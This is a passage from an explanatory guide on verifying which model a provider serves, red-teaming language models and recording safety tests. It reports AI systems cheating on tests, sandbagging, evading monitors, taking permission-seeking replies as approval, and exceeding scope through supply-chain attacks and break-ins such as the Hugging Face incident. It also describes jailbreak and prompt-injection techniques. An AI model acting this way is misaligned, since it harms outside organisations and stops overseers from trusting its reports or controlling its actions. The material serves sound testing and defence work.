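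*TOPLOC*, by Jack Min Ong and colleagues (2025), has the provider save a compact record of the largest values computed inside the model as it writes each answer. An auditor recomputes those values and accepts small differences. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space needed for the full values. In the researchers' tests, the method detected changes to the model, the prompt and the precision without any errors.

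In *DiFR* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues use the answer itself as evidence of which model produced it. The provider and the auditor share the random seed, which leaves very little freedom in the choice of each token, so an honest answer will differ from the auditor's prediction only at a few near-ties between tokens. The method distinguished a 4-bit copy from the original with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens.

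The auditor can recompute a random sample of the answers instead of all of them. If a provider substitutes the model on 5% of requests, a random sample of 59 requests has a 95% chance of including at least one substituted answer. The provider must hand over its records before it learns which requests are in the sample. For a closed model, only the developer or somebody it trusts with the weights can recompute the answers, so this method is more useful for checking a cloud partner than for checking the developer.

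### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof would let the customer verify which model answered without trusting the hardware or an auditor who has access to the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then sends each answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The customer can check the proof quickly, and forging one would require breaking the underlying cryptography.

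Producing the proofs is far too slow for a chatbot. In 2024, zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. In 2025, zkPyTorch reported about 150 seconds per token for Llama 3. At that speed, proving a 300-token answer would take 12.5 hours. A provider might accept the delay for a few disputed answers, but not for normal use.

| Method | Cost | What the customer has to trust | Present use |
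|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked summaries | A trained add-on for each model | The auditor, and that one model wrote both summary and answer | Research |
| Attestation | About 3% of throughput on a busy 8-billion-parameter model | The chip maker, the data centre's physical security and the published hashes | Some commercial services, including Apple's Private Cloud Compute |
| Recomputation | 258 bytes per 32 tokens with TOPLOC, plus the repeated work | Whoever holds the reference weights | Mainly distributed projects, such as Prime Intellect's training of INTELLECT-2 |
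| Cryptographic proof | About 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 | The cryptography and the published commitment | Research |

### What a customer can do today

Most customers will not be able to use any of these four methods. If the hospital from the earlier examples uses a closed model through a reseller, its most useful step is to buy instead from the developer or from a cloud platform that the developer names as a partner. This removes the reseller, which has the most to gain from substituting another model. If the hospital stays with the reseller, the contract should state where requests are sent and list the configurations that the reseller may use.

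The hospital can then build a private test from perhaps 100 of its own prompts, with patients' details removed, and save several answers to each from the developer's API. It should send these prompts to the reseller with the same settings, at irregular times and mixed in with normal work. Public benchmark questions are a poor choice because a reseller could recognise them. The hospital should also log the model ID and any system fingerprint, and compare each bill with the published prices.

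| Check | If the service passes | If the service fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reported model name or fingerprint value | Almost no evidence, since the provider writes it | A good reason to ask what changed |
| Private prompts with saved answers | No large, frequent change on this kind of work | Something changed, but not necessarily the model |
| Fingerprinting tool | Probably the right model family on the days tested | Moderate evidence of another model, especially if it names the same one repeatedly |
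| Equality test against one reference | No large difference from that set-up | The service differs from that set-up, perhaps for an allowed reason |
| Test against all allowed configurations | Compatible with the claim, though partial substitution may escape | Strong evidence of a breach, if the list and reference are right |
| Attestation with known hashes | Strong evidence of which weights are loaded, short of physical tampering | Don't send any data until the provider explains |

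A customer who gets a bad result should repeat the test on another day, and run it on the developer's API at the same time, before accusing anyone. If both services have changed, the developer probably updated something. If only the reseller's has changed, the customer can show the reseller the saved prompts and dated answers. A hospital that needs to know exactly which weights it is using should run an open-weight model itself, so that it can check the files.

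## How is a model attacked in testing, and what do the results show?

A hospital that has verified its model's files still needs to know how the model responds to attacks, so testers attack it before a real attacker does. The usefulness of their results depends on who made the attacks, how often the testers tried and which safeguards they left on.

### One test campaign, step by step

Suppose the hospital is testing a new version of its letter summariser before release. It first chooses a harm and an attacker. The harm might be a summary that reveals another patient's details, and the attacker might be anyone who can send the hospital a referral letter. This attacker can hide instructions in the letter but can't edit the system prompt. If the hospital only asked its testers to "check that the model is safe", they couldn't tell whether an attack had worked.

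The testers attack the frozen candidate release with its filters on. The hospital can also test with the filters off to learn what happens if an attacker gets past them, but it should record those results separately.

The attempt budget sets how many attempts, how many hours and how much computing power testers get, and what feedback they see. A tester who sees a filter's confidence score can adjust a blocked letter until the score drops, while one who sees only a refusal has to guess what to change. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the usual caps on computing power in tests of AI agents changed how capable the agents appeared.

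After the attacks, testers grade the model's answers. They can easily check whether a summary names the wrong patient, but an answer about chemical weapons is harder to grade because it can be partly useful to an attacker. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had language models list the details that a harmful answer to each question would contain. A grader then counted how many of those details appeared in the tested answer and compared the count with that of a model without safeguards.

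Automatic graders can score thousands of answers, but an attack may fool the grader instead of the model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, therefore checked their successful attacks by hand. A model can also distort a result by cheating. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI examined tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests at least some of the time, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. AISI reads the transcripts of its published capability tests to make sure that cheating hasn't inflated the scores.

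If an attack works, the hospital repairs the fault, for example by stripping invisible text from letters before the model reads them. The testers should then repeat the original attack, try variations on it, and run ordinary letters through the system to see whether the repair blocks any. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes such regression tests, which repeat earlier jailbreaks on the new model.

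Sometimes nobody outside the developer can verify a fix. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. According to Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, OpenAI produced a patch, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying it.

### Four kinds of attack

The hospital's testers might try these attacks:

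| Attack | Example | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | An employee disguises a request for prohibited information | The answer is detailed enough to be useful |
| Prompt injection | A letter contains a hidden instruction to leave out the patient's allergies | The summary leaves them out |
| Data leakage | A letter asks for details of other patients | Those details appear anywhere in the output |
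| Tool misuse | A letter gets the model to open files it doesn't need | The model requests the files |

These categories overlap, because an attacker can use a prompt injection to make the model leak data or misuse a tool. Testers should record how the attack got in, what it achieved and, for tool misuse, whether the gateway blocked the model's request. A blocked request does no harm, but it shows that the hospital is relying entirely on its permissions to prevent such misuse.

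The hospital can test for leakage by adding an invented patient with a unique name to its test records and having software search every output for that name. The search would miss a name that the model spelled backwards or translated, so somebody should still read a sample of the outputs.

Prompt injections are hard to filter because they needn't look hostile. In one example from Nasr and colleagues, the attacker presented a malicious action as a routine step that the model had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. A filter strict enough to catch such text would also block many genuine instructions. By OpenAI's own assessment, GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to make unauthorized transactions or lose data.

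### Experts, automated attacks and bounties

Experts are good at finding new kinds of attack, and the time they need is a rough measure of how hard a system is to break. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 announcement by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports that the time the institute's testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. Several hours of work is a serious obstacle for a curious teenager but not for a determined criminal, and the testers still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

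Automated attacks are easier to repeat than human ones, so they suit retesting and the search for small variations that get past a filter. They may miss ideas that a person would think of. On a selected set of defences and tasks, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people in their competition collectively succeeded every time. More than 500 people took part, so the result doesn't mean that one expert would beat the software. Automated attacks have improved since then. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

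In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find faults. This brings in a wide range of people and ideas, and may uncover mistakes in the software around the model. In Anthropic's first bounty for Constitutional Classifiers, one report looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answers correctly, but an error in the serving software let through up to 128 more tokens after each flag.

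A bounty's rules limit what it can find, since people work on whatever earns the prize. They may also give up when the prize no longer seems worth the time. For one later version of the classifiers, bounty hunters found no jailbreak that got the model to answer every question in full detail. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, after substantial effort and with automated tools.

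### How much can failed attacks prove?

Suppose every attack attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and one attempt doesn't affect another. The probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures, set this probability to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ 3 / n
```

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. After 300 failed attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of all 300 attempts failing would have been less than 5%.

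A success rate of 1% can still be a problem, because attackers can try more than once:

```
chance of at least one success in 100 attempts = 1 − 0.99^100 = 63%
```

| Failed attempts in the test | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | More than 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

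Real attempts are rarely independent, because attackers learn from refusals. Their 301st attempt may be much more likely to work than their first. Once they find a universal jailbreak, their success rate could jump from nearly zero to nearly 100%, and they can pass the method on to people with no skill. The table is therefore a poor guide to the chances of someone willing to spend a week on the problem.

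Repetition within the test causes the opposite mistake of counting the same evidence several times. Suppose the hospital's 300 attempts consist of ten ideas, each worded in 30 ways, and the wording makes no difference. The hospital has then tested only ten attacks. The upper bound on the share of ideas that would work is about 26%, assuming that the testers' ideas resemble those of real attackers.

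### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more detail about Constitutional Classifiers than developers usually give about their safeguards. The training examples, like those for the later Claude Opus 4 classifiers, came from a written list of rules, here called a constitution. Sharma and colleagues added translations, paraphrases, known jailbreak techniques and automatically generated attacks to them. One classifier checks the user's prompt. Another scores the answer after every token and stops it as soon as the score is too high, so users can start reading before the answer is complete.

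Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six with a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's. Participants did extract some harmful information.

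The prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human attacks also refused far more requests than later versions did. Anthropic then trained a more practical version and tested it on automated attacks excluded from the training data. This version refused more than 95% of the jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. These figures are for the later version only, so they don't establish that one system had both the prototype's robustness and the later version's low refusal rate for real users.

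Further testing revealed ways around the design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a long, harmless-looking text, or have the model answer in a code that the output classifier couldn't interpret without the prompt. Such tricks often make the answers worse. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues worried about how much this drop varied, since an attacker might find a trick that barely reduced the model's accuracy.

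They replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. To reduce the cost, they then put a much cheaper check in front of it. This check, called a linear probe, uses numbers that the main model has already computed while writing the answer. It sends only about 5.5% of traffic on to the full classifier. The table shows the results of bounty testing and the refusal rates on real traffic:

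| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost compared with the previous generation | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

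A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that answers more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of the 13 attacks on the previous generation answered all eight, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. So although the first bounty found no universal jailbreaks, that result didn't hold for a later system with the same basic design. In an estimated 1,736 hours of work, nobody found an attack on the newest system that answered all eight questions.

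The evidence that the newest system costs less to run is much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break. If it were as vulnerable as the previous generation, 198,000 independent attempts would uncover about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The attempts also weren't independent. Participants averaged about 114 an hour, so many were probably small variations on the same idea. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the structure of the bounty partway through.

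### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that the common practice of testing a defence on a fixed set of old attacks is misleading, because real attackers adapt to the defence. In October 2025 they tested 12 published defences, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

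The automated attacks repeatedly proposed a prompt, scored the result and used the score to propose a better one. Two of the defences tested were Spotlighting, which marks trusted text so that the model pays more attention to it, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two defences as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. MetaSecAlign trains the model to resist prompt injection, and the success rate against it rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

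Separate detectors did little better. Three of the four tested let more than 90% of adaptive attacks through, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. The defence MELON runs the model a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the model uses the same tools both times. Attacks succeeded against it 76% of the time when the attacking software had no information about how it worked. When the researchers gave the software details of the second run, it found instructions that made the model misbehave only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%. An operator who relies on keeping a defence secret should therefore also test it against attackers who know how it works.

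Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether each defence could be broken at all, and didn't measure the resources an attack would require. One well-known automated method needs 256,000 queries (512 in each of 500 steps) to find a short piece of attack text. A provider might notice an account sending that many blocked requests, but the attacker could spread them over many accounts or develop the attack on a downloaded model. The researchers still recommend detectors as one layer of protection, since these stop less sophisticated attackers.

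Constitutional Classifiers weren't among the 12 defences. Anthropic's bounties avoided the main fault of fixed tests, because participants could study each refusal and try something new. But to succeed, participants had to get answers to a series of questions, whereas someone attacking an e-mail agent may need only one successful injection to steal a password. A defence that does well by the bounty's standard could be inadequate for the agent.

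### GPT-6 Astra and the missing classifiers

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested whether it would attack people it hadn't been asked to attack (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). The researchers gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The instructions listed the networks it was allowed to attack, and the public internet wasn't among them.

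The whole environment was simulated. Another language model, usually Claude Opus 5, generated the results of Astra's commands and played the people Astra contacted. The researchers ran each of 100 scenarios five times and turned off the cyber classifiers that normally block such activity.

In 29.2% of runs, Astra tried a supply-chain attack, which means putting malicious code into an outside software project that the target appeared to use. It created false identities and sometimes submitted harmless code first to gain the maintainer's trust. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports this figure, along with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios.

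The 29.2% rate is for Astra without its classifiers, in scenarios AISI designed to bring out this behaviour, so it isn't an estimate of how often the public version attacks anyone. Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked much of what they saw. But many runs ended while Astra was still struggling with a simulated test meant to keep out bots, so the rate might have been higher with a longer time limit.

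The researchers took the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks in early testing and added one line to the instructions, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Operators should include such a line, but they can't rely on it to prevent every attack.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. Each time, an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. Operators can partly fix this problem by treating unanswered permission requests as refusals.

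OpenAI ran its own test of whether models exceed their permitted scope, also without production safeguards, and got the opposite ranking. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went out of scope in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. The two tests used different scenarios, so their results could both be correct, but a buyer who saw only one would misjudge how consistent the models are. In a later update to its system card, OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable across settings.

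The simulation adds uncertainty to the results. Astra sometimes noticed mistakes in its surroundings, and Souly and colleagues believe its awareness of being in a simulation may have driven some of the attacks. They still consider the behaviour concerning. In some runs, Astra also reasoned that the maintainer was a real person or that its code could affect ordinary users. It isn't clear how well such statements predict its behaviour outside a test.

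A test of what a model can do needs the same care with its configuration. In December 2026, AISI reported that Astra had taken control of a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. Even 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

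The test conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, switched off some Windows protections for technical reasons and had nobody watching the network for intruders. The result is good evidence that the models can attack such a network without help. It doesn't show that a customer could get the public version to do so, or that a company's security team would fail to stop the attack.

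### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organisations' systems during its own tests. According to Help Net Security, a misconfiguration had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet.

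AISI had a similar incident that July, although it had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines the most serious one, an attempted supply-chain attack by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had turned off the cyber classifiers for these tests.

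OpenAI says the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI considers this a possible cause. Turning off classifiers is a reasonable way to measure a model's underlying abilities. But it removes a layer of protection while testers are encouraging the model to attack something, so the test environment has to prevent harm on its own.

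AISI contained the incident within about an hour and halted related tests, according to IT Brief UK. It has since strengthened its test infrastructure and begun monitoring agents during evaluations. AISI ran the Zero Energy test with the internet off, but a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Testers should therefore try to escape a test environment themselves before putting a capable model in it.

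OpenAI has also tightened its tests with isolated environments, restricted network and tool access, and wider monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). But when OpenAI's researchers told Astra to avoid detection, it could sometimes carry out simulated sabotage without the monitors noticing, or deliberately do badly on a test.

Full simulation is the safest choice because the model can't reach anyone real, but the results are harder to interpret. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in a simulated version of its Mythos 5 incident. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave better if they believed the people were real, or they might be less likely to recognise a convincing simulation.

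There appears to be no public finding that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in changed any of the models stored there, and no public statement that anyone compared all the hosted files with earlier records. Users who saved a model's hash outside Hugging Face before July can check their own copy against it.

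## When is testing repeated, and what must be recorded?

A test result applies to one configuration and the attacks the testers tried. It goes out of date when the operator changes the configuration or somebody invents a new attack. Operators can repeat tests on fixed dates, after each change, or continuously while the service runs.

### Fixed dates, changes and continuous tests

Tests on fixed dates are easy to plan, and an auditor can easily check whether they took place. But a fault that appears just after one test can last until the next. On average it lasts half the interval:

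```
faulty answers before the next test = (days between tests / 2) × requests per day × fault rate
```

Suppose an online shop's customer-service model answers 5,000 requests a day, and a fault affects 0.8% of them.

| Time between tests | Average number of faulty answers before the next test |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 1,800 |
| 7 days | 140 |
| 1 day | 20 |

These figures assume that the next test catches the fault. As with the canary release, a test of 100 prompts has only a 55% chance of catching it, so a daily test of that size would let through about 52 faulty answers on average instead of 20.

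Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. If a daily test wrongly reports a fault 5% of the time, the shop's staff will investigate four or five false alarms every quarter, and they may start to ignore real alarms.

A deadline can encourage rushed work. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit in its own policy. Anthropic (2026) says the delay gave its teams time to get better performance out of the model, and that it then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed tests. A rushed test that underestimates a dangerous model is probably worse than one that is three days late, though it looks bad for a company to miss a deadline and then double it.

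Some scheduled checks stop being useful. Anthropic used to check a sample of its training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the check found nothing that other reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. A later re-run also found nothing.

Testing after each change focuses on the points where new faults are most likely. It works only if somebody notices the change, and a customer of a hosted model may never hear about an update to the provider's router or classifiers. Continuous tests can catch unannounced changes. Anthropic now signs all the text its models generate internally, as part of a system for checking that outputs come from a particular set of weights. The signatures have caught one rare, harmless fault. But continuous tests are automated, so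 they cover only problems that somebody has anticipated. Most operators will need both kinds of testing.

### An example schedule

This schedule is a made-up example for the online shop. The shop's model runs on a hosted snapshot and can look up orders but can't change them. "Saved attacks" are attacks that worked on an earlier release.

| Trigger | What the shop tests | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to the system prompt | 400 ordinary questions and all saved attacks | Before release |
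| New snapshot | The same, plus two days of new attacks by people | Before release |
| New tool | The same as for a prompt edit, plus attacks through any text the tool reads and direct tests of its permissions | Before release |
| Newly published attack | The attack and about 20 variations | Within two working days |
| Each quarter | New attacks by somebody who hasn't tested this system before, a practice rollback, and a request that the filters should block, sent through every route to the model | First week of the quarter |
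| No trigger (continuous) | 100 private prompts a day, and whether the release in service is the approved one | Always |

The shop runs the full set of ordinary questions after even a one-line prompt edit. One short instruction can lower the quality of the answers, as happened when Anthropic added a word limit to Claude Code's prompt. The shop's tests are automated, so running all of them takes little more effort than running a few.

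A new snapshot can change any of the model's behaviour, and the saved attacks were designed for the old snapshot, so the shop also pays people to look for new attacks.

A new tool can make an existing weakness more serious. If the shop lets the model issue refunds, a prompt injection that used to produce a wrong answer could now cost money. To test the refund limit directly, a tester bypasses the model, sends the gateway a refund request above the permitted amount and checks that the gateway rejects it.

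A newly published attack is a reason to repeat testing, because many more people now know how to break the system, even if it hasn't changed. The tests need to include variations of the attack, since a filter may recognise the published wording but miss a paraphrase.

The quarterly tests are meant to catch problems that none of the other triggers would reveal, such as a forgotten test account with the filters off. The interval need not be three months. A shop might reasonably test every month if its model can issue refunds, or less than quarterly if the model only answers questions about opening hours.

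### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic's experience with its contractors is a good argument for testing every route to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the case, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Anthropic introduced its biological weapons classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 they didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often without screening that could stop somebody who wanted to build a weapon.

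The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic's bug bounties couldn't reveal that the classifiers weren't running on this route, but one prohibited request from a contractor's account would have done so on the first day.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The search would have missed anything Sonnet 5 failed to recognise as harmful. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but it now considers similar undiscovered gaps more likely.

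In April 2026, Anthropic also learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key. They used the key to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic blocked the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. This may be the incident Bloomberg reported that month, but The Next Web doesn't connect the two.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

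Both disclosures come from a Risk Report, in which Anthropic assesses its own safeguards and security as well as the catastrophic risks of all its models together. A system card, by contrast, accompanies a particular release and focuses on that model's abilities and behaviour.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months. It also requires an extra analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when Anthropic finds that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks than the models already analysed in public, either because it might act against human intentions or because it might automate research. In the second case, Anthropic must publish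 the analysis within 30 days of the finding.

Anthropic published its second report on August 14, 2026, less than six months after the policy took effect. The report describes the situation on July 15, the earliest date the policy allows. Readers may therefore be relying on information that was a month old at publication and may be seven months old when the next report appears.

The August report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also retroactively raised its February rating of the risk that its models help people make known chemical or biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The original rating had not considered the contractors' platforms.

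Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but the correction is also a reason to be cautious about any company's rating of itself. The February report was written without knowledge of the gap, so even an honest assessment would have been wrong.

### Who reviews the reports?

Anthropic requires itself to get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that could double the pace of AI progress and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. A lightly redacted report therefore needs no outside review, even if the model is extremely capable. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic alongside its board, has been able to request a review since April 2026. According to The Next Web, it didn't request one for the August report.

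The policy requires reviewers to have experience with dangerous capabilities and no financial interest in Anthropic. They also shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. Anthropic gives them a version with almost nothing removed and asks for public comments within 30 days. They may publish anything except confidential information.

Internal scrutiny at Anthropic has become somewhat looser. The February version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had separate internal reviewers comment on each draft and gave ordinary staff the full report. Under the July version, Anthropic asks for internal feedback without specifying separate reviewers, and it guarantees the full report to only 200 employees. Other staff get a minimally redacted version.

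METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the February report. Anthropic had concluded, based partly on a survey of its employees, that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, but METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found the conclusion inadequately supported. METR was more positive about a separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the organisations that use it. Its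 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence "generally clearly represented".

For the August report, Anthropic asked its model Mythos 5 to review the draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes. The model called the part it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but wrote that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. It also noted that a system for keeping test material out of the training data had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had removed an important incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair but published the report without fully addressing them.

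A model trained by Anthropic isn't an independent reviewer of Anthropic, so its criticisms are useful mainly as a list of things for an outside reviewer to check.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it tests for severe risks. The previous version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from April 2025 and, according to The Decoder, combines automated tests with in-depth reviews. With each new model, OpenAI planned to publish a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk didn't increase.

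A report published at launch comes too late for some risks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in an internal test, and one of the models was unreleased. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training. OpenAI has also introduced continuous security testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

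Google DeepMind assesses risk at several points before and after deployment. Under version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, it carried out a full risk assessment the first time it released a new frontier model outside the company. It had already committed in February 2025 to writing a safety case, an argument that the safeguards reduce severe risks to an acceptable level. A governance body approves the safety case before general release, and the company keeps reviewing it afterwards (Google DeepMind, 2025).

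The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. One commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes it as an improvement overall but the new governance section as thin, because the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. An embedded evaluator has deeper access to models and internal information than an ordinary reviewer, who reads a finished report and asks questions about it. The evaluator could therefore notice a problem that the report omits because the company didn't know about it.

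Anthropic followed up on October 19 by setting a deadline of December 15, 2026 for a policy proposal on how governments can support such evaluators, who should pay them, what access they need and how to protect their independence. The deadline is a public policy goal and doesn't set a timetable for the company's own evaluators.

Independence is the hardest part to secure, because evaluators who work at a company every day may come to share its assumptions and can lose their access if the relationship goes badly. Anthropic (2026) suggested some protections in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments published in June. Developers could pay into a common fund instead of hiring evaluators directly. Governments could also rate evaluators and assign them at random, so that a company couldn't choose the most lenient one.

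### What a test record should contain

Whoever reviews a test needs to know what the testers did. Here is an invented record from the online shop:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Release and configuration | `shop-18`, with all filters on |
| Threat | A customer hides instructions in an order note to get another customer's address |
| Method | Two testers for one day, who could see refusals but not the filters' scores |
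| Attempts | 200, consisting of 20 ideas in ten wordings each |
| Result | One of the 20 ideas worked (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 25%) |
| Graders | Software searched for invented addresses, and one person read 50 answers |
| Failures | Full text of the successful attack and the model's answers |
| Repair | In `shop-19`, the gateway lets the model open only the current customer's orders |
| Retest | The attack failed 100 times out of 100; the model newly refused 2 of 400 ordinary questions |
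| Accepted risk | Nobody has tested instructions hidden in photographs; the shop will do so by February 1 |
| Approver | The head of security, who was not one of the testers |

The test record includes the release ID, which links to the version record, so the tester doesn't have to copy out every setting. The tester counts different wordings of the same attack idea as one. An accepted risk needs an end date, or people will forget they meant to deal with it. The shop should restrict access to the test record because it contains a working attack.

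The record should also name the version of the grader. On June 25, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had described a change to one benchmark's grading that wasn't yet in place when the company ran the published tests. The correction also changed the alignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low", to match the main text. Neither mistake necessarily affected the tests, but either could have misled a reader comparing scores or risk levels.

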